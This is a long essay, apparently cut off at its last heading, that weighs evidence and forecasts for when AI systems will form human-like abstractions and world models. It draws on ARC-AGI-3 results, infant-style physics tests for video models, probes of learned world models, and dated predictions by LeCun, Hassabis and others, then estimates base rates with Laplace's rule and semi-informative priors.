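Researchers also disagree about what the games measure. People see the grid as a coloured picture, but models usually receive it as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance. Its agent, SARBLOH, plans by writing search programs in Python and carrying out long sequences of moves. It cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in one run. On those levels, it typically needed 77% as many moves as the human baseline, which fits the idea that an agent plays well once it has understood the scene.

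The foundation had concluded the opposite about perception. In one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University, so the model could evidently read the grid. But that harness lets the model examine the game by running Python code, which may help it see as well as plan, and the two effects can't be separated from this comparison. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with and without the harness, so the benefit was far from general.

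A correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver used. In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state their rules for simple ARC-style puzzles. Some models matched human accuracy when they received the grids as text, but their rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did and often relied on surface features. For example, a model might describe the numbers in the cells where a person would say "the top object".

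*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes a test for such shortcuts that does not rely on what the model writes about itself. Researchers change a puzzle in ways that either keep or alter its underlying structure, and check whether the solver's behaviour changes only when the structure does. If a game's door opens when the player carries a square, recolouring the square should not change how the solver plays. If the door is changed to open for a triangle, the solver should look for triangles instead. A solver that is confused by the new colour, or keeps bringing squares after the rule changes, has learned something other than the rule.

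### Impossible events on video

ARC-AGI-3 can't measure event 2, a toddler's physical common sense, because models can play it without any video. Researchers have instead adapted experiments on infants.

Babies can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge towards a box. The screen either stopped where the hidden box should have blocked it or kept going through the space the box had occupied. The infants looked longer at the impossible version, which suggests they expected the box to still be there. Psychologists call this expectation object permanence.

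Jean Piaget placed object permanence at around eight or nine months, because younger babies don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. The age therefore depends on whether the test involves looking or reaching. Critics have also argued that babies might look longer at an event for other reasons, such as the screen moving more. In looking tests, babies grasp gravity later than object permanence, between about six and ten months.

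For a video model, the equivalent of looking time is its prediction error on possible and impossible clips. A careful test, on which guessing scores 50%, uses sets of four clips. A ball either rolls behind a screen or doesn't, and when the screen drops, there is either a ball or no ball. Two of the four combinations are possible. Each ending appears in one possible clip and one impossible clip, so a model can't succeed just by having a higher prediction error for an empty floor than for a ball.

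In 2025, Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues ran V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, on IntPhys, a test of this kind. V-JEPA's error was larger for the impossible clip in 98% of comparisons. Its scores on two other collections were between 60% and 70%. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that could also process video, did little better than chance.

That result is good evidence for latent prediction, but the comparison with language models has the same weakness as the comparison between looking and reaching. The researchers measured V-JEPA's errors directly, while the language models had to give an answer. Their internal activations may have contained the information without it affecting what they wrote. Similarly, the internal states of some video generators distinguished plausible from implausible motion better than their videos did.

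In 2025, Florian Bordes and colleagues released IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complex scenes, moving cameras and realistic lighting. Most of the models they tested scored near 50%, while people were almost always right. V-JEPA's earlier 98% therefore measured its grasp of object permanence in simple scenes, not a general understanding of objects. These results are more than a year old, though, so a forecaster needs scores for 2026 models to judge the present gap.

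LeCun makes a stronger claim about the systems at his company, AMI. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he says AMI's video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen. The article names no test and gives no score. The claim is plausible for simple events, given what V-JEPA could do in 2025. But without results on a test like IntPhys 2, the claim gives no reason to think that AMI's models have reached event 2.

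LeCun uses a much harder standard when he argues that language models will not be enough. According to The Next Web, he points out that there are no domestic robots, no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, and no machines that can match a house cat. These comparisons are fair, but they depend on motor control, hardware and safety as well as physical understanding. A robot with a perfect world model could still drop plates because its fingers have no sense of touch. The lack of domestic robots is therefore weaker evidence about abstraction than a failed video test.

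### A board and a city inside a network

Tests of behaviour can't show whether a system has one coherent model or many partial ones that happen to give the right answers. To find out, researchers have examined networks that learned small worlds whose structure is known exactly.

Othello-GPT is the best-known success. A readout can recover the board from its activations, but that alone doesn't prove that the network uses the board to choose moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who introduced the network in 2022, tested this by editing the activations so that the readout gave a board with one disc's colour flipped. The network's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network could not have memorised.

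A later study, by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in 2024, found much less favourable results. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, so an ordinary test would have suggested that they had learned the city's layout. But when the researchers reconstructed a map from the networks' directions, it contained streets that don't exist and connections that would require flyovers.

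Their tests compare different routes to the same place. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different streets, heading for the same hotel. The same moves are now legal for both. If the network treats a left turn as legal for only one of them, it isn't treating the corner as a single place. It can also make the opposite error and treat two different corners as the same one. A network can make both kinds of error and still predict the next turn nearly perfectly, because most corners have similar options and most journeys follow common routes.

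Detours exposed the errors. Networks trained on efficient routes failed much more often when forced to take detours, because they had to continue from places those routes rarely reached. Networks trained on random journeys had more coherent maps. Random exploration helped H-JEPA's lower level in a similar way.

The Othello and New York results are compatible. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello, and found that a readout could succeed even when the network treated two routes to the same position differently. A forecaster should give more weight to the route test, because it checks whether the network's predictions always agree with the board, while the readout checks only whether the board is somewhere in the activations. But all these networks are tiny compared with Astra and learned from a single kind of data. The New York failure therefore shows that good predictions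 can hide such a fault, but not that current language models have it.

### Children, drivers and data

Humans also need little experience to form abstractions, and how machines compare depends greatly on which experience one counts.

Transformer compares how much driving practice people and AI systems get. Florida requires a learner to log 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the real miles alone would take 8 million hours, or 160,000 times the learner's required practice.

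That ratio exaggerates the difference. Waymo's total includes miles that its cars drove with paying passengers after they had learned to drive, so it doesn't measure how many miles they needed. A human learner also begins with years of experience of streets, speed and other people. At LeCun's rate of about 4,000 waking hours a year, a sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 64,000 hours. If those hours count, the ratio falls from 160,000 to about 125. Adding Waymo's simulated miles, or evolution's contribution to the learner's eyes and reflexes, would change it again.

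The same calculation for physical common sense starts at ten months, when most babies know that unsupported objects fall and, at LeCun's rate, have been awake for roughly 3,300 hours. V-JEPA 2 trained on about 300 times as much video. But Garrido and colleagues found that a version of V-JEPA trained repeatedly on only a week of footage, far less than a baby has seen, still did better than chance on intuitive physics. So a model needs very little video to show the first signs of physical knowledge, but nobody has shown how much it would need to match an infant across a full set of tests.

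In ARC-AGI-3, Astra used half as many moves as people, the clearest case so far of a machine learning something unfamiliar more efficiently than a typical person. But it had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and perhaps on similar games. Event 3 allows this because it counts only experience in the new environment. Judging whether a machine could develop like a child requires counting earlier experience too, and by that measure machines still use vastly more than people.

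### What the results mean for the forecast

Event 3 may already have happened in its easiest form. In September 2026, a machine solved almost all of the ARC Prize Foundation's secret games, usually with fewer moves than the typical successful player. Forecasters should consider the event achieved for "any system" if their version of it accepts new combinations of familiar ideas and they aren't worried about practice on similar games. They should treat it as open if they require a concept that the system did not already have.

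Astra's games also provide a small example of event 4, a world model that people can read and use. In the Standard harness, its notes included lines such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, load and direction. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In the maze with the patrols, it wrote programs for navigation, combat and the patrols' movement, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. These programs are a symbolic world model of the sort Ruthenis wants, for a world that fits on a 64-by-64 grid. They would count towards event 4 only if outside specialists could use them to make correct predictions without Astra's help. It would also matter whether the method still worked in a world whose objects don't come as cells of a single colour.

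The notes are also relevant to event 1, though they aren't a test of it. In the Standard harness, Astra must select what to keep, and its score of 62.7% suggests that it often dropped something it later needed. It hardly ever failed when its hidden reasoning was preserved. Its explicit summaries therefore seem to be worse abstractions than what its internal state retains, and nobody has probed that state to see what it leaves out.

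For event 2, the evidence favours latent prediction over pixel prediction in simple scenes, but shows that systems were far behind people in complex ones, at least in 2025. The results from games are barely relevant to this event, because knowing that a coloured block falls in a grid is very different from judging from ordinary footage whether a stack of plates will hold.

All the high ARC scores came from systems built on language models. Even the first-place entry in a midyear round of the ARC-AGI-3 competition was a small open language model that wrote and ran Python (ARC Prize, 2026). This is evidence against LeCun's argument, in LeCun and Manyika, that developers must train a language model for every situation it may encounter, and that a pure language model can't plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal. Astra planned successfully in games it had not seen. LeCun could reply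 that a system that writes its own search program is no longer a pure language model, and that a grid of symbols suits such a system better than a kitchen does. Both points are reasonable, but they narrow his claim from human-level abstraction in general to abstraction from the physical world.

The sensory route has no comparable result. Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA in the maze it had trained on, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores include no JEPA or generative simulator, which leaves open whether either could succeed. Researchers could find out by training a latent-prediction model on video of many different games, with the moves recorded, and then testing it on the benchmark's secret games with no more moves than a person gets.

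## What researchers and forecasters have said about dates

Few published dates are for any of the four target events. Ruthenis has given one for event 4, a readable world model, but most of the others are for human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a company's first product. Several come from people who build the systems, and others from three outside groups. The forecasting company FutureSearch covers LeCun's start-up in *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, written in or after August 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The third group, Metaculus, is a website that combines forecasts from the public.

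The table converts each stated period into calendar years, counting from the date of the statement.

| Speaker and date | What the date is for | Stated time | Probability | Condition | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, October 2024 | His planned architecture works | Years, perhaps a decade (about 2034) | None given | Solving several hard problems | Designed it; worked at Meta |
| LeCun, October 2024 | Human-level AI | "Years to decades" | None given | World models | Same |
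| Domingos, early 2025 | AIs that develop their own world models | No date | None given | More research | None apparent |
| Ruthenis, September 2025 | Event 4 | 2028–2030 if optimistic, before 2035 realistically | None given | A small research group, then perhaps an engineering effort | Was raising money for it |
| Hassabis, April 2026 | AGI | About 2030 | 50% that one or two big ideas are missing | Progress on memory and continual learning | Ran Google DeepMind |
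| Hassabis, April 2026 | A complete simulated cell | About 2036 | None given | Better data or better learned simulators | Same; also ran a drug-discovery company |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050 | 50% | AGI arrives before 2100 | Varied |
| LeCun, July 2026 | Industrial uses of AMI's model | 2027 | None given; a hope | Refining the model until the end of 2026 | AMI's executive chairman |
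| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | 50% | None | Varied |
| FutureSearch, August 2026 or later | AMI's first public product, model or API | May 2028 | 50%; 80% for March 2027 to January 2031 | None | Author favours LLMs |
| FutureSearch, August 2026 or later | An AMI system beats frontier LLMs on a recognised benchmark | Before 2028 | 15% | None | Same |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None given | None given | Alphabet's chief scientist; runs a drug-discovery company |

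### LeCun's ten years

The ten-year figure often attached to LeCun comes from a talk he gave while he was still at Meta. TechCrunch's report of it, *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024), contains two estimates. LeCun said it would take years to get "everything here to work, if not a decade", referring to an architecture that, for example, looks at a messy room, receives a picture of a clean one as its goal, and finds a safe sequence of actions to clean it. He said separately that human-level AI could be "years to decades" away. The headline combined the two estimates and put human-level AI about ten years out.

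In December 2025, LeCun reportedly gave a more detailed estimate of five to ten years at best for animal-level intelligence and perhaps 20 or more for human-level intelligence. The table omits this estimate because the source is second-hand. Even 20 years would fit "years to decades", a range that rules out very little.

He has not given a newer date for human-level AI in later public statements, and his examples have hardly changed. In 2024 he pointed out that people learn to clear a dinner table by age ten and to drive by 17. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he told a Seoul meeting in October 2026 that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere. He called this a "huge gap to fill". Two of his ten years have therefore passed, and both examples still hold. This is weak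 evidence of delay, because he never said that progress would be steady.

According to FutureSearch, LeCun told Wired at AMI's launch that the company would release its first models "quickly", indicated elsewhere that there might be no product for about five years, and told the BBC in July that he hoped for industrial uses in 2027. All three statements could be true because they refer to different milestones. A laboratory can publish a research model in its first year, test another in a partner's factory in its second, and have nothing to sell to the public until its fifth.

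### Why a product date is not an abstraction date

AMI does not urgently need a product. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* lists industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and medical equipment among AMI's intended uses, and notes that the founders have asked for time. FutureSearch estimates that the money could support a team of 30 to 50 people for years, and sees a roughly even chance that AMI will not set a new price for its shares by the end of 2027. FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's valuation at that point is therefore the current $4.5 billion. However, Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, has said that the money will go first to computing power, which could use it up much faster than salaries.

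AMI has also disclosed little. Its vice president of world models, Michael Rabbat, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", but he would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a TechCrunch report.

FutureSearch's median forecast for the first public release is May 2028, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. An early release is plausible because LeCun's former laboratory at Meta regularly published trained models with its papers. The release could also come late, because AMI's early applications are going to selected partners. For example, the medical software company Nabla has an exclusive deal to build healthcare AI on AMI's models, and its use of them would not count as a public release.

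None of this predicts when a model will reach human-level abstraction. AMI could meet the release forecast tomorrow by publishing a small research model like H-JEPA, which ignores irrelevant detail in a maze but lacks a toddler's common sense. It could also reach event 2 privately and give the model only to Nabla, which would not meet the release forecast. World Labs, for example, already has a product, Marble, which generates 3D environments for people such as architects and filmmakers. Customers can find these environments useful even if the model cannot predict what happens when a shelf falls over.

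Dates for industrial applications need the same care. A model that predicts how one chemical reactor responds to its valves could save its owner a lot of money. It would need to represent temperatures and flows in that reactor, but could fail completely on a test of whether a ball still exists behind a screen. If AMI has a working factory application in 2027, forecasters should check how many unfamiliar factories the same model can handle before changing their dates for event 2 or 3.

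### The 15% benchmark forecast

FutureSearch's other forecast is more relevant because it compares what systems can do. It gives a 15% chance that, before 2028, AMI will release a world model that beats frontier LLMs on a widely recognised benchmark or in an independently verified test. V-JEPA's win over language models on the IntPhys test in 2025 doesn't meet these conditions, and there are also doubts about whether that comparison was fair.

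The 15% forecast is low largely because it requires a release before 2028. A median release date of May 2028 implies less than a 50% chance of that. If the chance is 40%, for example, AMI's implied chance of winning a suitable comparison, given a release in time, is about 38% (0.15 ÷ 0.40). The 15% figure therefore makes the forecast look much more pessimistic about the technology than it is.

AMI may not seek such a contest, since LeBrun describes world models as complementary to LLMs. FutureSearch puts most of the 15% on areas where LLMs are weak, such as planning from video and physical reasoning. Its author openly favours LLMs and had ranked AMI last among comparable start-ups, so a reader with more trust in latent prediction might reasonably choose a higher number.

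Newer work may already justify a small increase. On 29 October, LeCun and Balestriero put a study online. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, it claims that a small model given good data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. Both researchers helped develop the method. To satisfy the forecast, the LLM would have to be a frontier model, the test would have to be widely recognised or independently verified, and the small model would have to be an AMI release. Even if those conditions are not met, an independent replication would be good evidence for latent prediction.

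### Hassabis's approaching date

Hassabis has moved his date more than anyone else in the table. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away (late 2030 to late 2035). By April 2026 his date was "like 2030 or something like this", in a recorded interview, Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year at most, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years, in a profile that Mint republished as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

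Some of this shortening is just the passage of time. Someone who always predicted 2030 would have said "five years" in 2025 and "four years" in 2026. Between June and October, Hassabis took one year off the near end of his range and two off the far end, but because four months had passed, the calendar dates moved earlier by only about eight months and 20 months. Since December, the near end has moved earlier by about two years and the far end by about six, so most of the change is a real revision.

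"I'm updating nearer and nearer", he said in October. The trend alone doesn't justify predicting an even earlier date than his, because a forecaster who expects new evidence to bring their date forward should bring it forward now. Several revisions in the same direction may mean that the news has repeatedly been better than expected, or that the forecaster has been reacting too slowly. Four statements over ten months are too few to tell which.

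Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to AI agents that can carry out multi-step tasks, while 澎湃新闻 points to results at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. Both are relevant to AGI, but neither tests whether a system has learned physical common sense from video, so his revisions give little reason to change a date for the sensory version of event 2.

Hassabis has a stake in being believed. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that he stopped managing Google DeepMind day to day in August to become Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chair, and that Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion this year. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously. But he has probably seen results that Google has not published. A forecaster can account for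 both by giving his date some weight but widening the range around it.

### Missing ideas and missing data

Hassabis gave his roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are missing in the same April interview as his 2030 date. The two fit together only if he expects any missing ideas to arrive quickly. Suppose he thinks there is a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 (he has given no such figure). Even if AGI were certain by then without new ideas, there would have to be a 50% chance of it with them:

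0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

Researchers would therefore need a 50% chance of finding the ideas, making them work and building them into a large system within about three years. He may have become more optimistic since April that they can do this, or he may now think the ideas are less likely to be necessary.

Demis Hassabis has been fairly specific about what AI still needs to reach AGI. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026) that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, "has not been cracked yet". In April he added long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency across tasks. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he also included world models. He already assumes progress on world models in his AGI date, so the date isn't independent evidence that this progress will come.

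Domingos told Brodsky that nobody yet knows how to build AIs that develop their own world models. He gave no date, and his remark is compatible with a breakthrough next year or in 30 years, so it would be a mistake to count it as a late forecast.

In April, Hassabis also said he thought one particular world model, a "virtual cell", was about ten years away, or roughly 2036, although he expected AGI around 2030. He wants a simulation that biologists could disturb, for example with a drug, and that would respond accurately enough to save them experiments. His team is starting with the cell nucleus because it is relatively self-contained.

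One reason for the later date is a shortage of data. Hassabis knows of no technique that can image a living cell in nanometre detail without killing it. With such a technique, he said, modelling the cell would become a vision problem that his team would know how to solve. The other route to modelling the cell is to build better learned simulators. AGI might speed up either route, so his two dates may not be fully consistent, but it still couldn't analyse measurements that nobody has taken. An AGI date is therefore a poor estimate of when a particular science will have a world model.

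### Ruthenis's goal for 2025

Ruthenis is the only person in the table who directly dates one of the target events. In *Research Agenda*, he optimistically expects a process that produces a readable world model to take three to five years, and calls less than a decade "definitely" realistic. Counting from September 2025, the first estimate means 2028 to 2030 and the second means by 2035.

His estimate assumes a small group of researchers and perhaps a larger engineering effort afterwards. When he published it, he was mainly seeking money for his own work. He wrote that $40,000 would cover a year of that work, that he could usefully spend up to $1 million a year on ten mathematicians and engineers, and that he expected only one existing fund to support him. If he works alone for several years, his forecast won't have failed, because it depends on having a group. A forecaster who wants an unconditional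 date must also account for the time needed to raise the money and hire the group, and for the chance that this never happens.

He also says that once people have made the theory formal enough, AI systems that surpass humans at mathematics could reduce years of work to almost nothing. He does not rely on this, and calls the decade his pessimistic estimate for a world in which LLMs progress slowly. Dataset-assembly, the least developed of his three subproblems, was still far from formal enough in 2025, so better mathematical AI would not immediately solve it.

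An earlier goal gives some evidence of how well Ruthenis forecasts. At the end of 2023, he expected to have "intermediate solid results" by the end of 2025, on the way to a robust solution to AI alignment by 2030. In September 2025, he was "pretty satisfied" with his progress. By then he had a detailed plan, but he had given up on solving the full alignment problem directly and chosen the readable world model as a more achievable tool. Of his three subproblems, only abstraction-learning had a well-developed theory, partly because of work by John Wentworth and David Lorell.

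This met the goal only if a plan counts as a solid result. Ruthenis never specified what would count, so his being satisfied doesn't show that he met it. A cautious reading is that he made real conceptual progress in two years but changed his goal. His new range could be wrong in the same way, since useful work could appear on time without the readable model. The new forecast would be easier to score if he named an intermediate result that outsiders could check, such as a program that finds gliders in raw Game of Life grids.

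The other forecasters have even less of a record on these questions. LeCun's ten-year forecast runs until 2034, and FutureSearch's AMI forecasts have not reached their deadlines. Hassabis says that when he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, they predicted that AGI would take about 20 years. That forecast looks more plausible now than most people in 2010 would have expected, but nobody can judge its accuracy before 2030.

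### AGI forecasts as loose bounds

If an AGI definition includes everything that a target event requires, the event can't happen later than AGI, so it is at least as likely as AGI by any given year. According to Mint, Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. His proposed test, as Exame describes it, is whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. That is harder than event 3 (learning new concepts from human amounts of experience), for which much smaller concepts would count. If a system that meets Hassabis's definition exists by 2029, the open versions of events 2 and 3 will have happened by then too.

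The bound doesn't show how much earlier than AGI the events could happen, and it sets no limit for event 4 or for systems trained mainly on sensory data. An LLM could meet Hassabis's definition while every JEPA remained far behind. Transformer says LLMs are increasingly likely to pass some threshold of general intelligence before another approach can overtake them.

Forecast dates also vary by years depending on the definition. In July 2026, Metaculus forecast August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's definition instead requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could do that without knowing whether a stack of plates will fall, so meeting this definition would not guarantee event 2.

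The institute's expert panel gave a median year of 2050, but only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability for that was 80%. To remove the condition, multiply the two probabilities:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI by 2050, given AGI before 2100) × P(AGI before 2100) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance reaches 50% in some later year, when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). Finding that year requires knowing more about the distribution than its median.

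The 40% is only approximate, because the panellist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Consider a made-up panel of three:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Panel median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three panellists' own answers is 30%. Other panels would produce an error in the opposite direction. Multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median avoids this error, but it requires the individual responses.

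The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. About 40% by 2050 is therefore best treated as a rough minimum for the probability of event 3 in any system. A forecaster who accepts GPT-6 Astra's games as an easy form of that event will already have a much higher estimate.

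## Estimating from the history of research

A forecaster can use a base rate to make a first estimate without settling the technical arguments. The base rate is how often, or how fast, comparable past efforts succeeded. To find one, the forecaster needs to know when world-model research began and what happened to similar efforts.

### World models since 1990

The dates below come from a blog history, also called *World Models*, and from the works that Zhang and colleagues cite.

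| Year | Work | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Dyna, by Richard Sutton | A program learned a model of its environment and practised on imagined steps as well as real ones |
| 2018 | *World Models*, by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber | The model learned from images, and a controller practised inside it |
| 2019 | PlaNet, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues | Planning from images in a learned latent space |
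| 2020–2023 | Three versions of Dreamer, by Hafner and colleagues | Behaviour learned from imagined sequences, first in simulated control tasks, then in Atari games and Minecraft |
| 2022 | LeCun's position paper | The proposal for JEPAs |
| 2023–2025 | I-JEPA, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 | JEPAs for images, then video, then video with robot data |
| 2026 | LeWM and H-JEPA | A JEPA for control trained from pixels, then a stack of them trained together |

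Hierarchical world models predate H-JEPA. Zhang and colleagues cite a hierarchical video model from 2019, which was not used for control, and a hierarchical planner from 2022, which, unlike H-JEPA, learned from rewards.

The table lists nothing between 1990 and 2018, then something almost every year. Some of that change is real, because learning from images needed neural networks and computers that Sutton didn't have. But people who write histories also remember small recent steps better than small old ones. And a long list of steps doesn't show how many remain. In 2026, Oh still counted hierarchical reasoning and long-horizon planning among the field's major challenges.

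### How long other ideas took

In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that a published idea can take "five, ten, twenty, thirty years" to change an industry, and gives deep learning as an example. Counting from his 2022 proposal, that range runs from 2027 to 2052. Three other AI ideas show a similar spread.

| Idea | Early version | Success | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training neural networks by backpropagation | 1986 | 2013, when image recognition adopted them widely | 27 |
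| Searching a tree of moves and scoring the branches | 1960s | 2016, when AlphaGo beat a top Go player | About 50 |
| Attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input | 2015 | 2018, when Google's language model BERT used it | 3 |

All these dates are debatable. Someone who starts the first row with the artificial neurons of 1943 gets 70 years instead of 27.

Adoption was quick. LeCun recalls that nearly every mobile speech recogniser used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition. Most of the 27 years were spent getting the method to work well enough, and a target event depends on that stage. His range therefore probably overstates the delay between a working method and its use, but gives little information about how long a new method takes to work.

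### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns a run of failures into a probability. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance, p, of happening each year. This chance is its hazard rate, the probability that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Laplace starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After T years without success, the chance of another failure next year is (T + 1)/(T + 2). The chance of failure in all of the next n years is a product in which most terms cancel:

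(T + 1)/(T + 2) × (T + 2)/(T + 3) × … × (T + n)/(T + n + 1) = (T + 1)/(T + n + 1)

The chance of at least one success is therefore

n/(T + n + 1)

Take event 2, a toddler's physical common sense learned from natural video, which nobody has yet shown in a machine. At the end of 2026, the chance of success within five years depends heavily on when the effort began:

- From LeCun's 2022 proposal (T = 4): 5/10 = 50%
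- From Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 (T = 8): 5/14 ≈ 36%
- From Dyna in 1990 (T = 36): 5/42 ≈ 12%

The start date matters so much because only the failures lower the rule's estimate, and four failures shift the uniform prior very little compared with 36.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the count when the event first became much more likely than before. 1990 therefore looks too early, because nobody could then train a network on large amounts of video. But 2022 looks too late. LeCun had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before prediction succeeded on text, so if that success dates from about 2018, he began by about 2008. Counting from 2008 gives T = 18 and a five-year chance of 21%. Counting from 2022 would more than double that chance, which renaming an existing effort shouldn't do.

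When no start date stands out, the same post suggests averaging over several. The three dates above give an average of about 33%. A more elaborate version gives less weight to start dates for which the rule made the observed failures unlikely. Under the rule, an effort that had not yet begun had a 20% chance of going four years without success, an 11% chance of going eight and a 3% chance of going 36. Weighting the three estimates by these chances raises the average to 42%. The increase is a poor reason for optimism, because the weighting favours 2022 mainly for being the most recent date, with the fewest years of failure to count against it.

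The unit of time also affects the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that a uniform prior on the chance per month differs from a uniform prior on the chance per year. Counting in months from 2022 raises the 50% to 55%. Their corrected formula, n/(T + n), gives 56% whatever the unit. They warn that it will still be too optimistic when the record is short and there is prior reason to expect a long wait, and both conditions hold for a count that starts in 2022.

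The uniform prior also implies that success must come eventually. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives the usual example, in which Laplace's rule assigns zero probability to the sun rising every day for ever, however many times it has already risen. The rule likewise assigns zero probability to a research programme never succeeding. That seems harmless for event 2, since toddlers manage it. It is a stronger assumption for event 4 (a world model that people can read), because nobody knows whether a readable model of a complicated world exists.

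### A less optimistic prior

The uniform prior gives a new research programme a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten. But readers of LeCun's 2022 proposal had no reason to expect a machine with a toddler's common sense by 2023. In 2024, LeCun thought the architecture might take another decade.

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability chosen from comparable efforts. If that probability is 1/N, the chance of success within n years after T failures becomes

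n/(T + n + N − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Using it is like adding one imagined success and one imagined failure before the real record begins, while a first-trial probability of 1/76 is like adding one success and 75 failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of having succeeded reaches 50% after N − 1 years, so a typical duration directly gives a prior.

The table applies the formula to the five years from the end of 2026. The second row uses the 27-year median of the three cases above. The third uses Davidson's list of 11 successful scientific and technological efforts, whose median duration was 75 years. The last row is his central estimate for AGI.

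| First-trial probability | Counting from 2022 | From 2018 | From 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 50% | 36% | 12% |
| 1/28 | 14% | 13% | 7% |
| 1/76 | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| 1/300 | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The start date now matters much less, because a few extra failures barely change the estimate if the prior already implied a long wait. The choice of comparison cases matters much more, and Davidson also considers it the most important input. He thinks a reasonable forecaster could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

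For event 2, the last row is probably too pessimistic. Davidson's AGI can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and a toddler's common sense is a small part of that ability. The first row is too optimistic for any ambitious programme. If 20 such programmes had started in 2022 and none had succeeded by 2026, Laplace's rule would predict that ten would succeed by 2031. Davidson checks his own figures in a similar way.

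One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide to the report, objected that the framework is meaningless because research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on later trials. Davidson answers that the trials are a convenience. The formula describes a spread of beliefs about the total time needed, and a forecaster can judge that spread directly without believing that research consists of yearly random trials.

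This answers the objection about trials but leaves a problem for young programmes. LeCun told Manyika that a few conceptual breakthroughs are still necessary. Suppose two are needed, one after the other, and each has a 10% chance per year once researchers can start on it. The chance of the first within five years is 41%, but the chance of both is only 8%. Davidson compared his formula with such sequential models and found that the results agreed within a factor of two after a few decades, since by then most of the steps might be complete. That argument doesn't apply to a programme counted from 2022, which is only four years old, so a forecaster who uses that start date and believes several steps are missing should give lower probabilities than the table does.

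The framework also leaves out direct evidence of how close the goal is. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made its near-term estimates for AGI too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. The estimates need less lowering now, and for event 3 (new concepts from human amounts of experience) they may need raising instead, since GPT-6 Astra's games arguably meet an easy version of the event.

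### Programmes that nobody remembers

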